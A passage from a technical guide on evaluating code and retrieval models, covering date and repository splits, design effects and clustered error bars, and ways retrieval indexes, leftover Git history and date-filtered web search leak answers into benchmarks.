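Depending on the month, a test on a single month could have made the model look nearly useless or fairly good. Longer periods give steadier scores, partly because they contain more examples. Gurov's forecasts of code removal varied similarly, from 0.55 to 0.72 over five starting dates. The absolute scores of Dou and colleagues may be too high, because phi-2 probably trained on some of the same code before fine-tuning.

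Repeated tests also help to compare methods, because each method is tested on the same easy and hard periods. Dou and colleagues' method, which mixes selected older examples into each round of training, averaged 0.667 over the two-month periods, compared with 0.651 for training on the latest period alone. This difference is much smaller than the variation between periods, so a single test could easily have shown the opposite result. A paired comparison gave a p-value of 0.026, which is only modest evidence because Dou and colleagues tried several methods.

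### What a date split costs

The evaluator holds back the newest data, which are often the most useful for predicting what comes next. In the experiment by Dou and colleagues, a model trained on everything up to the split date scored 0.661, only 0.010 more than one trained on the last two months, and took about 16 times as long to train. If recent data matter that much, a model tested without the newest year may be weaker than the one a team would deploy. The team can retrain on all the data after the test, using the same settings, but no later data then remain to test the final model, so the score applies to the training method.

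Test periods can also be unusual. When Dou and colleagues used two-month periods, their two lowest scores were for May and June 2019 and May and June 2020. They link the first to a wave of processor flaws and the second to the rush online early in the pandemic. Both explanations are plausible, but they were offered after the results were known, and no one choosing a split date could have planned for either event. Testing on several periods is the best protection against an unusual one.

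Each extra test period usually requires another training run. Dou and colleagues' 41 two-month tests take about six hours on one graphics processor when each model trains only on the latest period, at 8.7 minutes per run, and about 94 hours when each model trains on all earlier data. For a large model, training once and testing on several successive periods takes less computing time. This shows how quickly the model becomes outdated, but not whether the chosen split date happened to give an unusually favorable result.

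Finally, results from a date split become outdated. *VulInstruct* (2025) builds its knowledge base only from flaws disclosed before the test period, but it still uses PrimeVul's fixed test set of 838 functions. Every function in that set was public by early 2024, so it no longer tests current models on future code. If a benchmark's makers publish the code that collects and splits the data, others can move the split date forward and rerun the test.

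## Combining both splits and counting what they cost

### One dataset, four cells

A hypothetical dataset has 12,000 examples, 200 from each of 60 repositories. The evaluator holds out 12 repositories (20 percent) and chooses a split date with a quarter of each repository's examples after it. The two choices divide the data into four cells.

| | Before the split date | After the split date |
|---|---|---|
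| 48 known repositories | 7,200 (training) | 2,400 (test) |
| 12 held-out repositories | 1,800 (test) | 600 (test) |

The 2,400 new examples from known repositories measure how well the model will handle future work in projects it has trained on, as a date split does. The 1,800 old examples from held-out repositories measure how well it handles unfamiliar projects, as a repository split does, but they don't test it on future work because the training data come from the same years. The last 600 examples are new and come from held-out repositories, so they form the combined split.

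An evaluator who reports only the combined score discards 4,200 test examples. These can't go back into the training set, because the older examples from held-out repositories would expose the model to those repositories, and the newer examples from known repositories would expose it to information from after the split date. Scoring them only requires running the model.

Suppose the model gets 60 percent right on new code in known repositories, 50 percent on old code in held-out ones and 48 percent on the combined cell. A reader who saw only the 48 percent could not tell whether the model struggles with new projects or with new code. The other two scores suggest that new projects are the main problem, since within the held-out repositories the model scores only 2 points lower on new code than on old code. Reporting them also gives a team with its own project history the 60 percent score it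 needs.

Keeping the cells separate also prevents the accidental mixing in Loose and colleagues' date split, where a growing share of the test commits came from unseen projects.

### Where the validation set comes from

The evaluator can make the validation set by splitting the 7,200 training examples the same way, holding out other repositories and using an earlier cutoff date.

```
def divide(examples, held_out_repos, date):
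    cells = {"train": [], "new": [], "held_out": [], "both": []}
    for x in examples:
        is_new = x.date >= date
        is_out = x.repo in held_out_repos
        if is_new and is_out: cells["both"].append(x)
        elif is_new:          cells["new"].append(x)
        elif is_out:          cells["held_out"].append(x)
        else:                 cells["train"].append(x)
    return cells

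outer = divide(all_examples, test_repos, split_date)
inner = divide(outer["train"], validation_repos, earlier_date)

# 1. Train candidates on inner["train"].
# 2. Compare them on the inner cell that matches the planned use.
# 3. Retrain the winner on outer["train"].
# 4. Score it once on the three outer test cells.
```

If the evaluator sets aside 8 of the 48 repositories and the newest 30 of each repository's 150 old examples, 4,800 examples remain for training the candidates. The validation cells have 1,200 newer examples from known repositories, 960 older examples from held-out repositories, and 240 newer examples from held-out repositories.

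A random validation set would bring the leak back, and it also matters which repositories are used for validation. In *Code2LoRA*, Hotsko, Li and colleagues (2026) kept separate validation sets for known and held-out repositories and used the loss on the held-out ones to decide when to stop training. That suits a tool for unfamiliar projects, but it may slightly understate how well the model could do in known ones.

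### Three test scores from one model

Hotsko and colleagues built a benchmark in which a model fills in the expected value in a software test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on one snapshot from each of 400 Python repositories, all from before 1 April 2025. They tested it on later changes in those repositories, on 51 held-out repositories from the same period, and on 92 repositories created after that date. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly. The fine-tuned model is their simplest, with one small set of added weights shared by all repositories.

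| Test examples | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later changes in known repositories | 29.3 | 61.3 | 32.0 |
| Held-out repositories | 31.5 | 55.1 | 23.6 |
| Repositories created later | 44.6 | 72.3 | 27.7 |

The newest repositories have the highest score, although they should be the hardest. Their answers are shorter, with a median of 7 characters compared with 12 or 13 elsewhere, and short answers are easier to match exactly. The model did better on them even before fine-tuning. Hotsko and colleagues therefore compare methods only within this cell. Running the model on every cell before fine-tuning is an easy way to notice such differences. Gains over that baseline are easier to compare than raw scores, but they still aren't a clean measure of leakage, since a gain of 20 points may be easier to achieve on short answers.

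### Why 600 examples can be worth about 100

The 600 examples in the combined cell come from only 12 repositories, and examples from the same repository tend to be similarly hard for the model. The 95 percent margin of error for a score of 50 percent is therefore wider than the 4 points it would be if the examples were independent.

Let *σ*² be the variance of a single example's score and *ρ* the correlation between the scores of two examples from the same repository. With *m* examples from each repository and *n* in total, the variance of the average is the sum of all variances and covariances, divided by *n*². Each example contributes its own variance *σ*² and a covariance of *ρσ*² with each of the *m* − 1 others from its repository. Examples from different repositories are independent, so

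Var(average) = [*nσ*² + *n*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *n*² = (*σ*²/*n*) · [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a standard tool in survey statistics. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size. If *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the 600 examples are equivalent to about 102 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √5.9, from 4.0 to 9.7 points.

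Even that margin is slightly too narrow, because the evaluator estimates the variation between repositories from only 12 of them. The usual correction replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.20, from the t-distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, which brings the margin to 10.9 points. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a similar problem, with several texts by each author, and found that formula-based intervals were accurate only when they used both the effective sample size and the right degrees of freedom.

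A correlation of 0.1 means that a tenth of the variance lies between repositories. If the average score is 50 percent, the repositories' true scores then have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

If the repositories differ in size, the formula uses a weighted average size instead of *m*, calculated as the sum of the squared sizes divided by *n*. For example, if one of the 12 repositories supplies 200 of the 600 examples and the others share the rest equally, the weighted average is 91 instead of 50, and the effective sample size falls from 102 to 60.

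A dataset's effective sample size depends on what is being measured. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimates at the median and about 621 at the 95th percentile. A model's accuracy and its rate of rare failures can therefore have different effective sample sizes on the same test set. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the design effect only approximates the variance, so entering 102 into an exact formula for independent trials gives a rough answer.

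### How strong the correlation is in practice

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the correlation for 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The median was 0.034, and 90 percent of the submissions fell between 0.007 and 0.073. The median dropped to 0.012 after Qiu accounted for difficulty, so much of the correlation came from some repositories having harder tasks.

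Questions within other kinds of groups are far more alike. Qiu also tested a small model on GSM-Symbolic, whose maths problems are variants of shared templates, and found a correlation of about 0.74 within templates. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with an average correlation of 0.90. Its thousands of questions therefore give only about as much information as 130 independent ones, which widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points. *DiagnosticIQ* also compared the four closest pairs of top models rule by rule and found no significant differences.

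| Correlation within a group | Value of 600 examples from 12 groups |
|---|---|
| 0.034 (SWE-bench Verified, by repository) | 225 |
| 0.1 (the invented dataset) | 102 |
| 0.74 (GSM-Symbolic, by template) | 16 |
| 0.90 (*DiagnosticIQ*, by rule) | 13 |

For current coding agents, a correlation of 0.1 is therefore a cautious assumption. With 0.034, the margin in the worked example would be 7.3 points. But Qiu's figure comes from 12 popular Python projects and may not hold for tasks such as finding security fixes, where the share of positive labels varies a lot between projects. An evaluator with earlier results on similar data can estimate the correlation from them.

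### More repositories beat more examples

Adding examples from the same repositories soon stops helping. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of repositories divided by *ρ*. With 12 repositories and a correlation of 0.1, it cannot exceed 120. The table compares different test sets at the same correlation and a score of 50 percent.

| Repositories × examples from each | Total | Effective sample size | Margin (points) |
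|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 50 (combined cell) | 600 | 102 | 10.9 |
| 12 × 150 (old, held out) | 1,800 | 113 | 10.3 |
| 24 × 25 | 600 | 176 | 7.8 |
| 60 × 10 | 600 | 316 | 5.6 |
| 48 × 50 (new, known) | 2,400 | 407 | 5.0 |

The old held-out cell has three times as many examples as the combined cell, but its margin is almost the same. Spreading the 600 examples over 24 repositories narrows the margin much more than adding examples does and takes no extra compute, but the evaluator has to find or hold out the additional repositories.

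Real results show the same pattern. In Qiu's experiment, the score on 100 GSM-Symbolic problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from only 10 templates. Using 10 problems per template instead of 5 would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2 percent.

Hotsko and colleagues tested one pair of models on 6,414 examples from 52 held-out repositories and another pair on 44,732 examples from almost the same repositories. When they treated the examples as independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the models was 2.1 points wide for the first pair and 0.7 for the second. When they accounted for the repositories, the widths were 4.1 and 3.3 points. Having seven times as many examples narrowed the interval by two thirds under the independence assumption but by only a fifth when repositories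 were taken into account, although part of this may be due to the different models.

### Error bars that respect the groups

The design effect is useful for planning a test. Once the scores are in, the evaluator can calculate the error directly, without estimating *ρ* first. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. If *s*ᵢ꜀ is the score on example *i* from repository *c*, and *s̄* is the overall average, then

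SE = (1/*n*) · √( Σ꜀ ( Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ꜀ − *s̄*) )² ).

The evaluator adds up the deviations within each repository before squaring them. These deviations mostly cancel if the scores in a repository are unrelated, but accumulate if the model does well throughout. If the average score is 50 percent, a repository with 50 examples and a score of 66 percent contributes (50 × 0.16)² = 64 to the outer sum. Fifty independent examples would contribute 12.5 on average.

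Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three text benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, where each maths question appears in several languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Clustering by repository made Gurov's intervals for code survival 2.4 to 19 times as wide. Miller advises reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, so that readers can see how much independent evidence there is.

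The other common method, the cluster bootstrap, resamples whole repositories. The evaluator draws 12 repositories at random from the 12 in the test set, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, then computes the score on all their examples. After several thousand draws, the middle 95 percent of the scores form the interval. This also works for F1, which isn't an average of individual scores.

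To compare two models, the evaluator should take the difference between their scores on each example and apply either method to the differences. Much of the variation between repositories then cancels, because a hard repository usually lowers both scores. The same cancellation helps when comparing cells that share repositories. In the invented results, the 12-point drop from known to held-out repositories has a margin of about 12 points, so it is close to what chance alone could produce. The 2-point drop from old to new code has a smaller margin, about 5 points, because both scores come from the same 12 repositories. This smaller margin assumes that each repository is equally hard in both periods.

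Both methods become unreliable with few repositories. Qiu drew sets of 40 SWE-bench tasks and checked how often a 95 percent interval from the cluster bootstrap contained the score on all 500 tasks. The interval did so 91 percent of the time with 8 repositories, 82 percent with 4, and 53 percent with 2. It never did with 1, because resampling a single repository can't show how much repositories differ. Qiu got close to 95 percent coverage in the most concentrated sets by estimating the correlation from other systems' results and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. Results from three earlier submissions were nearly as useful as results from ten.

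In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that clustered standard errors also give intervals that are too narrow on small test sets. They recommend a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. It was the only method they tried with the right coverage at every size, although it had an advantage because the simulated data followed the same model. Additional tests in which the model's assumptions didn't match the data still mostly favoured the Bayesian approach. With 12 repositories, it is worth calculating the interval in two ways and reporting the wider one if they disagree. Bowyer and colleagues have published code for their method, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) supports clustered errors and paired comparisons.

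### What a random split would save

On the invented dataset, a random 80/20 split gives 9,600 training examples and 2,400 test examples from all 60 repositories. The combined split has 25 percent less training data, and its main test cell is a quarter the size of the random split's test set.

Losing some training repositories may not matter much. Hotsko and colleagues trained their main method on different numbers of repositories and tested it on the same held-out ones. It scored 60.9 percent with 50 training repositories, 61.3 with 100 and 63.8 with 409, but fell to 61.2 with 500, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. If other methods behave similarly, going from 60 training repositories to 48 should lower scores very little.

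The loss of precision is more serious. With a correlation of 0.1, the margin when estimating the score for repositories in general is 4.5 points for the random split and 10.9 for the combined cell. The combined score also depends on which 12 repositories the evaluator draws. If two teams each drew 12 from a large pool and trained equally good models, a 7-point gap between their scores would not be unusual.

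The combined split avoids the inflation that comes from training on the test projects and on later code, but its standard error is about 5.0 points, compared with 2.3 for the random split. Expected squared error is the squared bias plus the squared standard error, so the random split estimates performance on new projects more accurately only if it inflates the score by less than √(5.0² − 2.3²), or about 4.4 points.

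The actual inflation can be above or below that figure. In one version of the benchmark by Hotsko and colleagues, the test examples from known repositories were a random sample. A fully fine-tuned model scored 55.9 percent on them and 51.4 percent on held-out repositories. About 1 point of that 4.5-point gap existed before fine-tuning. In experiments by Loose and colleagues, switching from a random to a repository split lowered F1 by 16 to 28 percent when the models' only input was the code changes. An evaluator can't know the size of the inflation without running the stricter test. More data would also shrink the combined split's error, whereas a larger random split would only measure the inflated score more precisely.

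With enough computing time, grouped cross-validation with a fixed split date gives both precision and separation. The evaluator trains five models, each on the old examples from 48 repositories, and tests each on the new examples from the other 12. This gives 3,000 test examples from all 60 repositories and a margin of roughly 4.4 points, about the same as for the random split. Repeating the split a few times takes less computing time. Loose and colleagues did this with three draws for some of their results.

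### When a random split is the better choice

A random split is suitable when the model will label the rest of a fixed archive. The results don't need to generalize to other projects, so the margin doesn't have to account for variation between repositories. In the invented dataset, the margin for the random split would be about 2 points.

A random split is also reasonable when the examples have no meaningful groups or order, such as exercises written independently by different authors, one each. If every source contributes one example, holding out sources is the same as holding out examples.

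With only two or three repositories, a repository split mostly measures how unusual the held-out repository is. A date split is usually better if the team will keep working on those projects, and a random split is acceptable if the examples have no usable dates. Either way, the evaluator should limit claims about the model's performance to those projects.

During development, a random split is a quick way to check for bugs in the training code, because a model that fails even on that split is unlikely to do well on new projects. It is a poor basis for choosing between models, since the ranking of Code2Vec and Code2Seq reversed between splits.

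The same model can also provide a random-split score for comparison with older papers. This requires holding back ten random old examples from each of the 48 known repositories, which gives the missing fourth test cell 480 examples and leaves 6,720 for training.

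## Limiting what a retrieval system may look up

Splitting the training data does not control what a system looks up during the test. Even if the evaluator removes the calendar fix from the training data, the system can still retrieve it from the index.

Answers can also come from outside the index. Worked examples in the prompt can contain them, and a coding agent can read the rest of the repository, search its Git history or search the web. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched the Git history for an issue number, as a developer with the same task would have done, found the developers' original fix and passed the tests. The fix was also on the web, so keeping it from the agent would have required blocking both the Git history and web access.

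### A rule for each query

A training split needs one cutoff date, but retrieval needs a cutoff for each query. The system may return only material that was available when someone would have asked the question, and never the test item or its copies. For a query about a reminder bug on 3 March, it must not return a fix for a calendar bug made on 10 March. For a query about the calendar bug a week later, it may return the reminder fix if the planned use allows retrieval from the same project.

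Each version of a document therefore needs two dates, one for when it appeared and one for when somebody changed or deleted it. An index that stores today's text under the date of first publication will return later knowledge with an old date on it. The filter itself is short:

```
def search(query, index, allowed_repos, k):
    candidates = [
        d for d in index
        if d.visible_from < query.date <= d.visible_until
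        and d.repo in allowed_repos
        and d.item_id != query.item_id
        and d.copy_group != query.copy_group
    ]
    results = rank(query.text, candidates)[:k]
    save_log(query, results)
    return results
```

The evaluator finds the copy groups with the same near-duplicate search it runs on the training data. Every document needs a group, even a group of one, because otherwise two documents with an empty group field would count as copies of each other. The filter removes copies regardless of date because vendored or ported copies often have no reliable date.

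The evaluator has to filter out forbidden documents before the system ranks the rest. If the system retrieves five results and the evaluator then deletes three that are copies of the answer, the model gets two results where a real user would have had five, and its score comes out too low. Some ranking methods also weight words by how rare they are in the whole collection, so the evaluator should calculate those weights from the permitted documents only.

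For code, the simplest dated index is a snapshot of the repository at the commit just before the test change. Using an older snapshot can introduce errors. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) studied functions whose parameters had changed in a single commit, and found that retrieving the outdated version could lead a model to call the function the old way. In a preliminary version of the study, the labels on the retrieved snippets contained words that revealed the experimental condition, so the researchers had to make the labels neutral and repeat the whole evaluation. An audit should therefore cover file names, identifiers and headers as well as the retrieved text.

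### HumanEvo

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards more realistic evaluation of LLM-based code generation*, measured the effect of an index that is too new. Their benchmark, HumanEvo, has 200 Python and 200 Java tasks. In each task, a model writes one function of a real project. Earlier benchmarks of this kind took the surrounding code from the latest version of the repository, which causes two errors.

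Zheng and colleagues call the first error *future context leakage*. In their example, a developer added the function `register_lookup` in January 2019, and the nearly identical `register_instance_lookup` followed in September 2022. A model that has to write the 2019 function can retrieve the 2022 one and adapt it. The second error is *useful context missing*. In 2015 a developer wrote a function that closely resembled an existing class and then deleted the class. The developer could look at the class while writing the function, but a model with the latest version of the project can't.

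Restoring the old repository fixes both problems. Zheng and colleagues took their functions from merged pull requests, which record the base commit, the last one before the change. Checking out that commit removes everything developers added later and brings back what they deleted. Getting the old versions to run was the laborious part. Zheng and colleagues started with 12,039 pull requests, kept those that added both a function and tests for it, rebuilt the software environment for each project version, and ran the tests with and without the developers' change. They kept a task only if the change made at least one failing test pass.

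They then cut each repository into snippets, retrieved those that shared the most words with the description of the missing function, and gave them to seven models. The table shows the percentage of functions that passed the tests.

| Model | Python, latest version | Python, restored | Java, latest version | Java, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 29.0 | 22.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 30.5 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
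| CodeLlama-34B | 31.5 | 24.0 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 30.0 | 23.0 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 31.0 | 25.0 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 32.5 | 25.5 | 18.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4 | 34.5 | 26.5 | 20.5 | 14.5 |

Every model loses 6 to 8 points in Python and 2.5 to 6 points in Java. The ranking hardly changes, so a reader who only wanted to know which model was best would not have been misled much.

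Zheng and colleagues also tried choosing the context by file, for example the target file plus the files it imports. Across all their experiments, scores fell by between 10.0 percent (from 30.0 to 27.0) and 61.1 percent (from 18.0 to 7.0), and they quote this range as the inflation. Inflation is more naturally measured relative to the score after the drop, which makes the largest figure 157 percent.

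The totals don't show how many tasks changed in each direction. On Java, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 20 tasks only with the latest version and 10 only with the restored one. Zheng and colleagues attribute the 10 to missing context, though some could be chance, since a model's answers vary between runs. Leakage is clearest for GPT-4 on Python, where the model solved 15 tasks only with the latest version and none only with the restored one.

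An index can inflate scores even if it isn't years too new. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 51 Python tasks when given the repository at the correct commit, 60 when given a version two minor releases later, and 65 when given one ten releases later. Restoring the correct commit lowered performance most on functions that depend on code outside their own class, with an average relative drop of about 31 percent, compared with 14 percent for functions that depend only on their own class.

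The models are long out of date and had probably trained on some of these projects, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison between the two columns is more reliable because the model and the task are the same in both.

### Cheaper ways to go back in time

Rebuilding an old environment for every task takes a lot of work, and others can have trouble reusing the result. In *SpecAgent*, Ma, Koul and colleagues (2025) wanted to use HumanEvo but couldn't get its environments to run, so they started from the current code of 11 projects and removed the traces of each target function.

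Deleting only the function is not enough, because other code can still reveal what it does. In an example from Ma and colleagues, one file defines `save`, and another imports it, calls it on a result and then prints "saved". If only the definition is deleted, the second file still shows what the function takes and roughly what it does. If the call is deleted too, the import and the message remain. Ma and colleagues therefore had an agent find and remove everything connected to the function while keeping the rest of the project working.

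Their own system explores a repository in advance and prepares notes for a model that completes functions. With the cleaned repositories, Qwen3-8B solved 27.9 percent of 980 tasks and Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 28.0 percent. When the system could explore a version with only the target function removed, they solved 30.9 and 34.3 percent. Some of that gain may be fair, because that version may also reveal which function the developer is about to write. With ordinary keyword search on the leaky repositories, the smaller model scored only 1.3 points higher than with no retrieval. A leak can matter much more for an agent that reads call sites and works out what they imply than for a simple search.

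Unlike restoring the repository, this method cleans the current version of the project. A similar function that somebody added years later may therefore remain, as `register_instance_lookup` would.

*A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses real history but only one snapshot per project. It builds the index from the repository at a chosen date and makes tasks from the pull requests merged afterwards. The index must exclude descriptions, code changes, review comments and test results from after that date. Using one snapshot for every task saves a great deal of work, but later tasks may depend on code that developers added after the snapshot, so the system has less information than a real assistant would.

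The task description can leak as well, because people usually write up a pull request after making the change. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) stripped file names, paths and newly introduced names from the prompts in a follow-up study, *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents*. The task was to predict which files the developers had changed. In the earlier study, with the standard level of detail in the prompt and no index, Claude Opus 4.6 scored an F1 of 0.72 on DragonFly, a database, and 0.61 on React, a library for building web pages. In the follow-up, it scored 0.43 and 0.30. The number of React tasks also changed between the studies, so the stricter prompts may not explain the whole drop.

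### Later commits left on the disk

Checking out an old commit changes the files an agent sees, but later commits stay in the repository's hidden Git folder unless someone deletes them. Later commits remained in SWE-bench-Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in several programming languages. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the code for building the test environments removed later history only from Python projects. In the others, it removed only the link to the online repository, so the local copy still held the fixes. Some task descriptions also mentioned a pull request number, which an agent could use to find the commit containing the fix.

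When the researchers removed the later commits and reran eight models, none scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each model ran only once per condition, so the 2-point drop could easily be noise. An 8-point drop is 24 tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance. Since the models lost different amounts, the leak could have changed their ranking.

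It is better to delete only the commits, branches and tags that come after the base commit than to replace the whole history with a single commit, as *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* does by default. A real assistant would have the older commits, and they can be very useful. *SWE-Time* (2026) tests whether models can find the commit that first introduced a fault. They scored 62.0 percent overall with the old code and changes available and 28.0 percent with only the commit list and other metadata. That task is about history by design, so ordinary repairs probably depend on history less.

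### When the same repository belongs in the index

A company that sells a coding assistant doesn't train it on a new customer's code, but the assistant can read that code as soon as the customer opens the project. An evaluator who keeps a repository out of training therefore doesn't need to keep it out of the retrieval index. If the evaluator removed it from both, the score would measure how the assistant performs without access to the project it is working on.

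| Planned use | Training data | What the system may retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant for new customers | Other repositories | The customer's code and history up to the query's date |
| Assistant for one team | The team's earlier examples and others | Everything the team had by the query's date |
| Monitor for unfamiliar packages | Labelled examples from other repositories | The package's code, but no labels for it |
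| Labelling a fixed archive | The part already labelled | The part already labelled, of any date |

In the first row, the repository split applies to training, and only the date limits retrieval from the customer's project. In a combined split, the index likewise includes the test repositories' older code if the assistant will have access to that code.

Code and labels need separate treatment. A monitor that looks for unannounced security fixes can read every commit of a new package, but nobody has yet marked which ones are fixes. An index of labelled commits from that package would supply information that the monitor's users don't have. If labels do exist, they should be dated by when they became known.

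Because the calendar fix reuses lines from the older reminder fix, a search for near-duplicates may put both in one group. The filter above would then hide the reminder fix from the calendar query, even though the team's own assistant would have found it. The evaluator should apply the copy filter only to documents that are later than the query or have no trustworthy date if the goal is to predict how useful that assistant will be. If the goal is to find out whether the model can solve unfamiliar problems, the evaluator should keep the filter on all documents. Reporting both scores takes one more run.

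Retrieval still helps when it is limited to a correctly dated snapshot of the repository. In the follow-up by Sun, Yu and colleagues, a map of the project's packages and modules, built only from that snapshot, raised Claude Opus 4.6's F1 from 0.44 to 0.51 on DragonFly and from 0.28 to 0.32 on React.

### Matching tasks instead of dates

Filtering by date does not prevent leakage in some collections. For example, an agent that operates websites by looking at screenshots and clicking may look up similar tasks in a store of completed ones. If the store contains the test task itself, the agent can replay the recorded clicks, regardless of when they were recorded.

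Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FocusMem*, deal with this by comparing tasks. Their agent retrieves up to three stored episodes at each step, and they exclude any episode that matches the current query in one of three ways:

- It has the same task identifier.
- It comes from the same annotated instance.
- Its instruction has the same template once the variable parts are blanked out.

The template check is the most effective at catching tasks that repeat with only the details changed. "Find a red jacket under $50" and "Find a blue kettle under $30" share few specific words, but both fit the template "Find a [product] under [price]", and the clicks that solve one nearly solve the other. Because the two tasks have different identifiers, comparing identifiers would not stop the system from retrieving the episode for one while solving the other.

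Zhang and colleagues apply the same three checks to their training data, which must not match any task in the store or the tests. They also filled the store with separately written tasks. These come from the same websites as the tests, so the agent may still learn how a site's search form works, as a deployed agent with past experience would. A rephrased instruction could pass all three checks, because new wording such as "Show me jackets that cost less than $50" produces a different template.

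FocusMem completed an average of 48.3 percent of tasks across five benchmarks, compared with 33.7 percent for a simpler memory with the same store and retrieved episodes. Both systems used the exclusion rule, so this comparison doesn't measure its effect. The agent without memory completed 28.5 percent, but Zhang and colleagues treat this only as a reference point because the store contains demonstrations from the same websites.

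### Web search with a date filter

Tests of forecasting systems often use questions whose answers are already known. The evaluator picks a past date, lets the system search the web as of that date, and scores its forecast immediately instead of waiting months for the outcome. This method depends on the search engine's date filter.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that filtering search results by date is unreliable. Website owners edit pages without changing the publication date, old articles carry sidebars with current news, and search engines sometimes have the wrong date for a page. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to the period from January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October.

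The ranking of search results can leak later information even if every page predates the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. Today's search engine probably ranked them highly because of what happened in 2020, and filtering the pages' text cannot remove that hint.

Paleka and colleagues relied on selected examples and acknowledged that they had no proof the flaws had inflated published results. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the leakage in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, set the search engine's date filter to each question's opening date, and had a language model judge about 100 pages per question.

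| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The judge gave the same score as human annotators on 76 percent of a sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, so the percentages are approximate. But leakage was too common to be explained by a few misdated pages. It was also more common for older questions. With Google, 46 percent of pages contained later information for questions from 2021, compared with 27 percent for questions from 2025, as one would expect if websites keep editing their pages.

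Some of the leaks would be hard to catch with any filter. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, so checking that date would not have caught the leak. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that listed no war. The page did not state the answer, but a careful reader could infer it.

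El Lahib and colleagues also measured the effect on forecasts using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. On 93 questions, a model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with only the strongly leaking ones. This gap overstates the usual effect, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model saw about five leaking pages on their own instead of among dozens of harmless ones. With no search at all, the model scored 0.244, almost the same as with clean pages.

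Deleting pages that mention later events is the easiest repair, but it introduces its own bias. Paleka and colleagues point out that if an article originally supported the wrong forecast and its publisher later corrected it, the filter removes the article, so the system never sees the misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time would have read. Original figures can also be lost. Enron revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original numbers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore calls for reconstructing data as they stood at each date, revisions included.

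The safest source is a collection of pages that somebody saved before the outcome was known. El Lahib and colleagues describe a system by the company FutureSearch that returns only saved pages but ranks them using live Google results, so the ranking problem remains. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking with simple word matching or an older embedding model, though the results would probably be worse. Another option is to do without search. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) gave models a fixed package of news for each of 11 moments in a conflict, with nothing published later. However, whoever chooses the articles may know what happened next and favour those that turned out to matter.

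### Checking what the system retrieved

A filter can have a bug, so the evaluator should log every query, the date applied to it, and the text and version of each result. Links alone are not enough because the linked pages can change.

The simplest audit is to search the system's log for the answers. *Agent2World* (2025) looked for runs of ten tokens shared between the reference solutions and everything its web-searching agent had read, and found none in 50 tasks. This rules out verbatim copying of ten or more tokens, but the check would miss a copy with a variable renamed every few words.

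For agents that run commands, the log also shows what they tried to look up. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web access and the Git commands that display history. Where an agent's settings can't enforce the ban on those commands, a successful run counts as a failure if the log contains one of them. This rule is easy to apply but may fail an agent for reading old commits, which is legitimate. Removing the later history and repeating the run would give a fairer result.

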